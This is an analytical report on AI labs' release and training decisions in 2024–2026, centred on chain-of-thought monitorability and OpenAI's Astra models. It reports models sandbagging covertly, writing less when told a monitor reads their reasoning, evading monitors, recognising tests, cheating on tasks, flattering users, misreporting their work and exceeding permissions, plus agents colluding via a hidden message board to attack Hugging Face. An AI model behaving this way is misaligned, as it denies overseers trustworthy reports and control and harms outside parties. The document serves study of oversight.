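Researchers had warned about designs like this more than a year before OpenAI released Astra. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its roughly 40 authors included Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it.

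Korbak and colleagues base their argument on the structure of a Transformer, in which information moves only upwards through the layers while the model works on one token. The lower layers can work further on an intermediate result only if the model writes it down. A long enough sequence of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which people can usually read because models learn language from human writing. Korbak and colleagues distinguished this need from a model's tendency to think out loud when it doesn't have to, which might disappear if the model learned that someone was watching.

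Recurrent depth reduces a model's need to write out its reasoning, because it gives intermediate results another way back to earlier layers. Korbak and colleagues cited early research on the technique and warned that models reasoning in this hidden form "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts". They also expected problems from ordinary training, where much longer RL runs could push the written reasoning away from legible English, and labs might make it less reliable by scoring it directly or by training final answers to look good.

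"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that developers create standard tests of how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results in system cards, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. The paper suggests that a lab might return to an earlier version if monitorability fell during training. A lab considering an architecture without readable reasoning might also consider whether to proceed, and explain its decision in the system card if it released the model.

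Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later said that if reports about Astra were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Many researchers did think no lab should build models with hidden reasoning, but the 2025 paper only asked labs to "consider" monitorability, and its signatories wrote as individuals rather than for their employers. The paper also cautioned against firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form, because some kinds of supervision might make models safer. Pachocki could therefore sign it and still approve a modest use of recurrent depth.

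OpenAI followed part of the advice. It published a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) and included monitorability results in Astra's system card, but it did not describe the architecture in the card's section on data and training.

### The proposals and the report on Astra

In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, an author of the 2025 paper and then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this change. Mikita Balesni, who had joined OpenAI after co-leading the paper, posted a link to the draft in an internal Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki.

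By August, Balesni and some of his colleagues had written a similar proposal. They argued that companies should agree not to pursue designs that prevent humans from seeing a model's scratchpad. Balesni told the Journal that he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it and that he had removed company secrets from the version he shared.

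Balesni was an expert on the subject, objected in private, and reached people with the authority to act, but his proposal almost certainly came too late to change Astra. OpenAI had already concluded by 7 August that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities, so its researchers must have chosen the architecture well before then. The proposal could still have limited what OpenAI built next. The Wall Street Journal reported no agreement between the labs, although OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed that monitorability required an industry-wide commitment, "including from OpenAI". The company later dismissed Balesni and two colleagues over their handling of sensitive information, an accusation they dispute.

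The public learned about Astra's design from a news report. On 1 September, OpenAI promised extra chain-of-thought monitoring for the model in its post on the path to release, but did not mention recurrent depth. The same day, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) described the technique, citing a person with knowledge of Astra's development who said it improved the model's performance but made less of its thinking visible. According to the article, this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra, but people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried that developers might take the technique further.

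Pachocki replied on X that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In other words, Astra performs at most about twice as many consecutive steps per token as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Kahn reported that several other OpenAI researchers also criticised the article, and that the company said it had limited the use of loops to keep the model's reasoning legible.

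OpenAI's staff thus disputed how much Astra used the technique, but did not deny that the model used it. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. His factor of two sets an upper limit on the depth, but we cannot tell from it which layers Astra repeats or how often. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI also accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but says this was not intentional. Other reports suggested that OpenAI had deliberately made Astra's reasoning less visible to improve the model's capabilities. The company had not confirmed this when TNW published *Astra appears to think without showing its work* on 5 September 2026.

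### How much harder Astra is to monitor

In Astra's system card, OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). To measure monitorability, the company had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check records of Astra's work for problems such as cheating on impossible coding tasks. The score depended on both how many real cases GPT-5.6 Sol caught and how many innocent ones it correctly cleared, so it could not score well by flagging everything.

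OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that a monitor reading only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at greater length, but did not close everywhere. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion changed Astra's answers, but the model's written reasoning justified them on apparently independent grounds. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better on Astra than on Sol.

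OpenAI also tested how well its models could control their reasoning by asking them to follow arbitrary rules in it, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. A model with this much control over its reasoning may also be able to leave out anything incriminating.

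In another experiment, researchers instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. When they told the model that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, it wrote much less and the monitor missed more of the successful attacks, although nobody had asked the model to evade the monitor. A monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught every attack.

The results on sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, bear most directly on formal safety reviews. OpenAI told its models to give wrong answers to some questions about dangerous subjects and to hide what they were doing. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. The Safety Advisory Group relies on capability tests, so a design that makes sandbagging harder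 to detect also makes the group's evidence less reliable.

OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while working on software. Astra could not solve them without writing out its reasoning, and a monitor with full access detected the extra work every time. OpenAI found no sign that the model could conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

The reason monitorability fell is less clear. Tomek Korbak, who co-led the 2025 paper with Balesni, was working at OpenAI when it released Astra. Gizmodo reported that he attributed the decline to the model being more intelligent, not to changes in its architecture. His opinion carries some weight because he had warned about opaque architectures and was investigating the decline from inside the company. He was also one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, so he was hardly an uncritical spokesman. But he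 made the statement as an employee, and outsiders could not examine the experiments behind it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that without any written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person up to 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute had limited time for testing and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training. If the increase is real, recurrent depth could have contributed, but so could the better pretraining that Pachocki described. To separate the two, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with an otherwise identical model that had no loops. Sol doesn't allow that comparison because it differs from Astra in many other ways.

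If Pachocki and Korbak are right about the cause, the problem will be harder to fix, because a lab can remove a loop from its next model but will not want to make that model less intelligent. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo noted that it had not defined the limit. Whoever sets that limit will have more influence over future models than most of the people who review those models.

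### Astra and the models that follow it

Several of the safety experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about OpenAI making the technique seem normal. They feared that competitors would copy it and add more loops until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher and another author of the 2025 paper, wrote that a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers did not worry him much, but he feared a gradual increase to many more.

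Others objected to Astra itself. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called OpenAI's use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on the agents' written reasoning to work out what happened in the attack on Hugging Face. A future investigation into models with less readable reasoning would have less evidence to use.

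Pachocki and his critics agreed that a race towards unreadable models would be dangerous but disagreed about what might start one. Pachocki blamed reporting that could lead competitors to believe OpenAI had already abandoned readable reasoning. His critics thought OpenAI's actual use of loops gave competitors enough reason to join one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might", and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. The perplexity limits Pachocki proposed in November would restrict how capable models become, but a restriction on loops would address the design more directly.

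Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued on X that the chain of thought was too fragile to serve as a long-term basis for safety, and that labs should not make keeping it legible a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, replied that a method's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it is still useful and nothing can replace it. Achiam's argument supports investing in other ways of inspecting models, but it does not show that labs can safely lose this one before those alternatives work.

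OpenAI says it limited the loops in Astra to keep the model's reasoning readable, which its chief scientist, Pachocki, had supported for years. This might be evidence that his concern for monitorability influenced the design. But heavily looped models are difficult to train, so the engineers may have had their own reasons to stop at a modest depth. Crediting Pachocki would require knowing whether OpenAI rejected a deeper version that worked well.

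Outside evaluators are unlikely to find out how a model was designed. Anthropic has agreed to give staff from METR "employee-like access" to its systems, but The Wall Street Journal reported that the company excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give regulators a report on each new model, including five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. TNW pointed out that only inputs and outputs remain when a model stops putting its reasoning into text. Evaluators can measure how readable a finished model's reasoning is, but they must rely on the lab's scientists to explain its design.

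### The compute promised to Superalignment

A research programme needs compute as well as approval, and at OpenAI even a chief scientist could not guarantee the compute. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the effort.

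The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total compute grew fivefold, the promised amount would be 4% of the new total. OpenAI also gave no yearly schedule, so it could have supplied the chips steadily or left most of them until the fourth year.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to 20%. About half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told the magazine that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI could have argued that it still had three years to meet its commitment, but it dissolved the team that same month and moved the work into other research groups. Leike, who had just resigned, said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

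Sutskever and Leike could decide how to use the chips they were given, but not how many they got. OpenAI could have made the promise enforceable by reserving a fixed block of chips for the team, or by reporting the team's share to the board every quarter. The case is an imperfect test of what a chief scientist can obtain, because Sutskever's position weakened after he took part in the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Pachocki, who succeeded him in May 2024, saw the company put enormous resources into reasoning models. But those models also brought in customers, whereas Superalignment competed for chips with products that earned money.

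### Yann LeCun at Meta

Yann LeCun could not persuade Meta to base its main AI effort on his ideas, despite having one of the best scientific reputations in the industry. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, founded Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) in 2013, and later became chief AI scientist. LeCun argued for years that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, because predicting text does not teach a system enough about the physical world. He wanted instead to build "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next.

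Meta paid for this research and let LeCun criticise language models in public, but it put far more money into building them. Researchers at FAIR created the first version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, and the company released it in February 2023. Meta assigned later versions to a separate group that worked more closely with its products. LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that FAIR had offered this group new ideas, but that the group preferred safe and proven methods.

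LeCun's position weakened after Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spent more than $14 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to run the new Superintelligence Labs. When Shengjia Zhao became chief scientist there in July, LeCun said that his role in long-term research at FAIR had not changed. Meta now had two chief scientists, and Zhao was responsible for its frontier models. LeCun began reporting to Wang, and in October the company cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR. The following month LeCun announced that he was leaving to found a company that would develop world models.

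LeCun now runs a business based on the approach Meta declined to back, which may bias his account of these events. Zuckerberg may simply have judged that language models were the better bet, as every other frontier lab had. LeCun did get the outcome he wanted in at least one important decision. He was a prominent advocate of open models, and Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 for others to download and adapt. But Zuckerberg had his own reasons for that policy, including not wanting to depend on competitors' closed systems, so it is hard to tell how much difference LeCun's support made.

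## Arguing over whether a model is ready for release

Once a lab has built a model, its staff have to decide whether to release it on schedule, delay it, restrict who may use it and for what, or cancel it. Safety frameworks settle some of these decisions in advance, but they help less when a model misreports its own work slightly more often than the last one did, or when an experienced tester finds it odd to talk to. Reviewers then have to persuade executives that the fault justifies holding back a product that other teams have spent months preparing.

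### How test results become a decision

Reviewers work with several kinds of evidence. Automated tests give scores, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses. Specialists called red-teamers try to make the model misbehave, and staff use it for ordinary work and report what bothers them. For a consumer product, a lab may also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

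These results often conflict, and labs have no formula for deciding how much extra deception to accept in return for better code. Reviewers usually compare the new model with the one already on sale and ask whether anything important has become worse. If something has, the lab can train the model further, add a filter or limit access. It then has to repeat the tests, because training that fixes one fault can cause another.

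A fixed launch date limits what reviewers can find. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of every 1,000. If reviewers try 1,000 independent conversations, they have a 37% chance of missing the problem (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). They need about 3,000 conversations to reduce that chance to 5%. A product that handles a million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 of these failures daily.

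More computers can speed up that kind of testing, but they do little to speed up a study of whether a model helps people plan a laboratory procedure, or the work of an expert who needs several weeks to learn how to get the most out of the model. When time is short, a lab is likely to drop the slow tests first. It may also test an unfinished version while training continues, but it then has to assume that the results still apply to the final model.

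The launch date also changes what reviewers have to prove. They can say they don't know enough yet when no date is set, but after executives have booked a launch event, saying so sounds as if they looked for problems and failed to find any.

### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. Its three sources said that before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that the team had squeezed the tests into one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but it was not the best way to work, and the company was rethinking its approach.

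The Wall Street Journal later reported that the testers had nine days rather than a week. According to its sources, the testers worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results, because executives wanted to launch before Google's event. The Journal also reported that a later analysis found GPT-4o had exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's system card, published in August, rated that risk "medium", a level at which the company's framework allowed release.

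OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. If the medium rating was correct, the company did not break its own rule. But the testers had to approve the model before they could check their work, so the rating does little to justify the executives' decision in May. The launch went ahead on the planned date, so the testers' complaints could at most have changed later practice.

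Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported a similar dispute over o3, a reasoning model. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company now gave staff and outside groups days for evaluations that had once taken months. Some people testing o3 had less than a week, whereas OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

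OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This reply is partly convincing, because OpenAI knew much less about what to expect from GPT-4 than from o3, and it had shown an early version of o3 in December 2024 and invited outside safety researchers to apply for access. But the o3 it released on 16 April 2025 was a different model from the December version, so earlier testing could not fully replace a review of the final one.

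METR, an independent evaluator, had about three weeks to test o3 before OpenAI released it on schedule. METR caught the model cheating on between 1% and 2% of its attempts at test tasks, sometimes in sophisticated ways, but three weeks was not long enough to establish the extent of this serious fault. It cautioned that testing a model's capabilities before release was not enough to manage the risks.

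### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one lost argument in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated people's doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which it published a week later, OpenAI explained how the update passed its review:

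1. Researchers combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. They added fresher data, made better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and introduced a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers.
2. People tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the new reward had probably weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.
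3. The update did well in automated tests. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among those it required before a launch, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.
4. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
5. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy.
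6. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update.

The A/B test could not settle the disagreement because it measured whether people liked the new version, and people like flattery. This preference had also distorted the training, so two favorable results that seemed independent had the same cause. Among the reviewers, only the testers had evidence that did not depend on this preference.

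The New York Times reported in November 2025 that these testers included the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. It said the A/B test had also found that users of the new version were more likely to come back the next day. This gave the company a commercial reason to favor the test results.

OpenAI's reason for discounting a vague objection was understandable. Testers often dislike something about a new version, and a lab that stopped for every bad impression would release very little. But this was a routine update that no customer was waiting for, and a few days' delay would have given the testers time to turn their unease into a specific test, such as asking the model to comment on obviously foolish plans.

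Users noticed the problem within days. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. The company later called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to consider blocking launches over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when it couldn't measure them perfectly, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its reviews and let volunteers try some updates early.

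The testers were right to object before the decision, but OpenAI changed its procedure only after the public reached the same conclusion.

### Anthropic holds back Claude in 2022

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The company wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the model in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Time magazine reported in 2024 that Anthropic had also wanted more time for safety testing and feared a launch would set off a race between AI companies.

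In hindsight, the decision to wait hurt Anthropic commercially. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months, while Anthropic did not launch Claude until March 2023. By then, OpenAI's launch had removed much of the reason for waiting. Anthropic explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so releasing Claude would do less to speed up the competition.

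Anthropic may not have known how much it was giving up by delaying its release. Even OpenAI, which had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, did not expect such demand. Anthropic was also a small company with no experience running a consumer product. It might have delayed somewhat for these reasons alone, but its stated concern about a race fits what its founders had said when they left OpenAI.

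Researchers at Anthropic didn't have to persuade their superiors to hold a model back, because researchers ran the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and several of his co-founders were researchers too. The case shows that researchers who control a company can hold a model back, but not that they can persuade an executive who disagrees with them.

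### OpenAI shelves "adult mode"

The dispute over "adult mode" concerned what an existing product, ChatGPT, should be allowed to write. Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that it would produce erotica for verified adults starting in December. OpenAI missed that date and a later one, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely.

The Wall Street Journal reported that members of OpenAI's council of outside advisers on well-being had warned that users could become emotionally dependent on a sexual chatbot and that children might get access to it. At one point, according to the Journal, the software meant to estimate users' ages classified about 12% of minors as adults. Some staff also opposed the plan, and investors questioned whether the income would justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation.

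Opponents could cite the age estimates' error rate, which was hard to dismiss. At 12%, the system would let through 120,000 of every million minors who used the service. The testers of the sycophantic update had no comparable figure.

OpenAI gave up adult mode even though its chief executive had publicly promised it, so the objections may well have mattered. The advisers' influence is hard to separate from the investors', however. OpenAI was also dropping video generation at about the same time to concentrate on fewer products, which would have given it another reason to cancel a controversial feature. Staff and advisers probably helped to delay adult mode, but the other pressures were enough to explain its cancellation.

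### Astra with restricted cyber abilities

GPT-6 Astra's review in August 2026 led to a restricted release. OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Reviewers could not rely on that result because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so they built a second test from 20 serious, more recently publicized flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

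Human experts then had the model attack well-protected software. It found new flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a web page. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control. These assessments completed the case for rating Astra "Critical", which an automated score alone might not have justified.

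The reviewers also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation during which the attack had happened and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The comparison is encouraging, but it cannot rule out a rare failure, and OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood.

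OpenAI decided it could release Astra, but not give everyone all of its abilities. It trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks, and the model refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI gave the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them to defenders through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for security work. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) described a staged launch for the rest of the model, with selected organisations getting access a few days before paying ChatGPT users.

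OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. The launch review caused only part of this delay, which overlapped with the training pauses that followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI also had a recent precedent for limiting access. At the US government's request, it began releasing GPT-5.6 in June to a small group of partners, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Astra's restrictions followed from OpenAI's framework and from test results that would have alarmed almost any reviewer. Researchers influenced the outcome by producing those results, but no public account describes an executive who wanted an unrestricted launch and had to back down.

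### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, it confirmed that it had cancelled the launch. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done.

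According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name. The model sometimes gave false accounts of its actions. It also continued with tasks when it should have asked for permission, and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

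The second fault was closely related to an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that GPT-6.1 was less prone to "model laziness", in which a model stops before it has finished a job. If an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) can't access a file it needs, a lazy one stops, while a more persistent one looks for another route, which the user may not have authorised. Training that rewards finished tasks can therefore encourage a model to exceed its permissions. Jain said the right balance was still difficult to find, and *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quoted Jain as saying more generally that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

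The published accounts do not say who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly but may not have made it. Under OpenAI's framework, the decision belonged to Altman or his designee, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Journal's report, attributed the original concerns to researchers who had tested the model internally. Most likely, researchers found the faults, Jain's organisation judged them too serious, and Altman or his designee agreed. It is unclear whether anyone argued for launching.

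GPT-6.1 was deceptive about completed work and tended to overstep instructions. OpenAI had promised to take such faults more seriously after the sycophantic update, though they do not necessarily push a model past a threshold for catastrophic harm. This time the reviewers could also point to a decline on two evaluations, rather than a feeling that something was wrong.

Other circumstances made the cancellation easier. OpenAI had just paused some work with its most capable models after an agent evaded network restrictions, and the public had learned that one of its models had accessed an Australian health database. Launching an agent that was worse at staying within limits would have been hard to defend that month. OpenAI also still had a current flagship, since GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks. According to InfoCity, the pause did not cover GPT-6.1, so it is less likely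 that a lack of training time forced the cancellation.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not make it. The public had to rely on OpenAI to find the faults, set the standard and apply it. A lab with less money, or with rivals further ahead, could have seen the same test results and released the model.

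### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI planned to investigate why GPT-6.1 had become worse, put its base through more rounds of reinforcement learning, and use it to develop further GPT-6 models. Less than eight weeks after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also compared the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, which it was already selling, so the September decision had not stopped the whole GPT-6.1 generation.

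The safety results were less clearly an improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviewed the system card and found that OpenAI rated the new models about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly tests of agents at work. But the new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their task reports. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, and the successor it released was still worse than GPT-6 Astra in one aspect of reporting.

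GPT-6.2's remaining fault may have been much milder, since omitting an obstacle is not always as serious as falsely claiming to have done something. OpenAI may also have decided that the model's other results compensated for the fault, or it may have lowered its standard. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1's scores and the pass mark for each test to tell which explanation is right, but the GPT-6.2 overview uses GPT-6 Astra as the baseline for its comparisons.

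OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, had declined during development, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model the company released at its "High" level for AI self-improvement, and OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

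Mowshowitz thought unchanged alignment scores were bad news, because a model that recognises tests can behave better in them than in ordinary use. His argument weakens the case that OpenAI had fixed the problems its reviewers found in September, though it does not prove that GPT-6.2 was worse than its scores suggest.

### Comparing the decisions

The four questions for testing a claim of influence give different answers in these cases:

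| Case | Did someone object beforehand? | Did the decision change? | Cost to the lab | Other sufficient explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Testers felt rushed; a formal request for delay is not public | No | None from delay | Not applicable |
| o3, April 2025 | Testers complained about the time allowed | No | None from delay | Not applicable |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes, expert testers | Not until after release | A public reversal | User complaints explain the reversal |
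| Claude, 2022 | The company's leaders had their own concerns | Anthropic held the model back | The chance to launch before ChatGPT | Possibly, a small company with no consumer product |
| Adult mode, March 2026 | Yes, advisers, staff and investors | Yes, OpenAI shelved it | A promised feature and its revenue | Investors' doubts and a narrower product range |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Reviewers found Critical abilities | OpenAI restricted access | Weeks of delay and interrupted work for users | The framework's rules and the Hugging Face attack |
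| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers raised concerns during testing | Yes, OpenAI cancelled it | A planned flagship launch | Public scrutiny may have been enough |

The GPT-6.1 case is the best evidence that reviewers working under executives can stop a launch, although public scrutiny makes it hard to be sure. The reviewers had measurements that executives could compare with those of an earlier model, and OpenAI could keep selling that model while it worked on a replacement. The GPT-4o testers had neither advantage in May 2024, because their results were incomplete and a delay would have let Google present first. The sycophantic update is harder to excuse on commercial grounds, because OpenAI could have kept the previous version running, and it went back to that version four days later.

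## Pausing and resuming training in 2026

Unlike a launch review, which can keep a finished model from the public, a pause in training can stop a lab from making the model more capable. OpenAI had never paused development over safety before the summer of 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Between July and October, the company stopped several kinds of work, for different periods and on different conditions. Anthropic said in mid-August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, but disclosed at the end of the month that it had stopped some of its riskier tests and training.

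### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which models try to turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but METR later found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents had built their own message board, which researchers discovered only afterwards, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

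Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that with hindsight "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL runs, and did not monitor every other job in which a model used tools. It later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

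### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Containers are closed-off software environments in which a model can run code. OpenAI also halted inference (using a model rather than training it) in its research clusters wherever a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and then checked each type of job separately. Some jobs resumed under the new controls, while others had to wait for further changes.

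OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. It then continued with smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The company announced this on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended, without giving exact dates. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later launches, according to 刘 (2026) in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

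The restrictions tightened on 7 August, after the finding that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI moved Astra's safety and alignment jobs into higher-security environments first, and many other jobs were still waiting on 18 August.

This did little to slow OpenAI as a whole, according to the company's own data. In the week after 7 August, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, as The Next Web reported, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2% and made up for about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that Astra had used about a quarter of the computing power in the analysis, and that the total fell by about 2%. They cover one week and one set of restrictions, so they don't measure the effect of the earlier RL pause, but they show that a lab can pause its most dangerous model and keep nearly all its chips busy. Some of the reallocated computing power may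 have gone to safety research, since Altman said OpenAI had shifted a lot of compute to alignment and monitoring.

OpenAI held back its largest planned frontier RL run for longer. On 18 August the company said it was first using smaller training runs to observe how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. On 1 September it wrote that it had restarted the large run on 28 August, "after the new safety and security requirements were put in place". It did not report what the smaller runs had shown. The environment may have become safer without much change in the evidence about the model, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI went ahead because of the safer environment or because of new evidence. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

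### The September pause and how it ended

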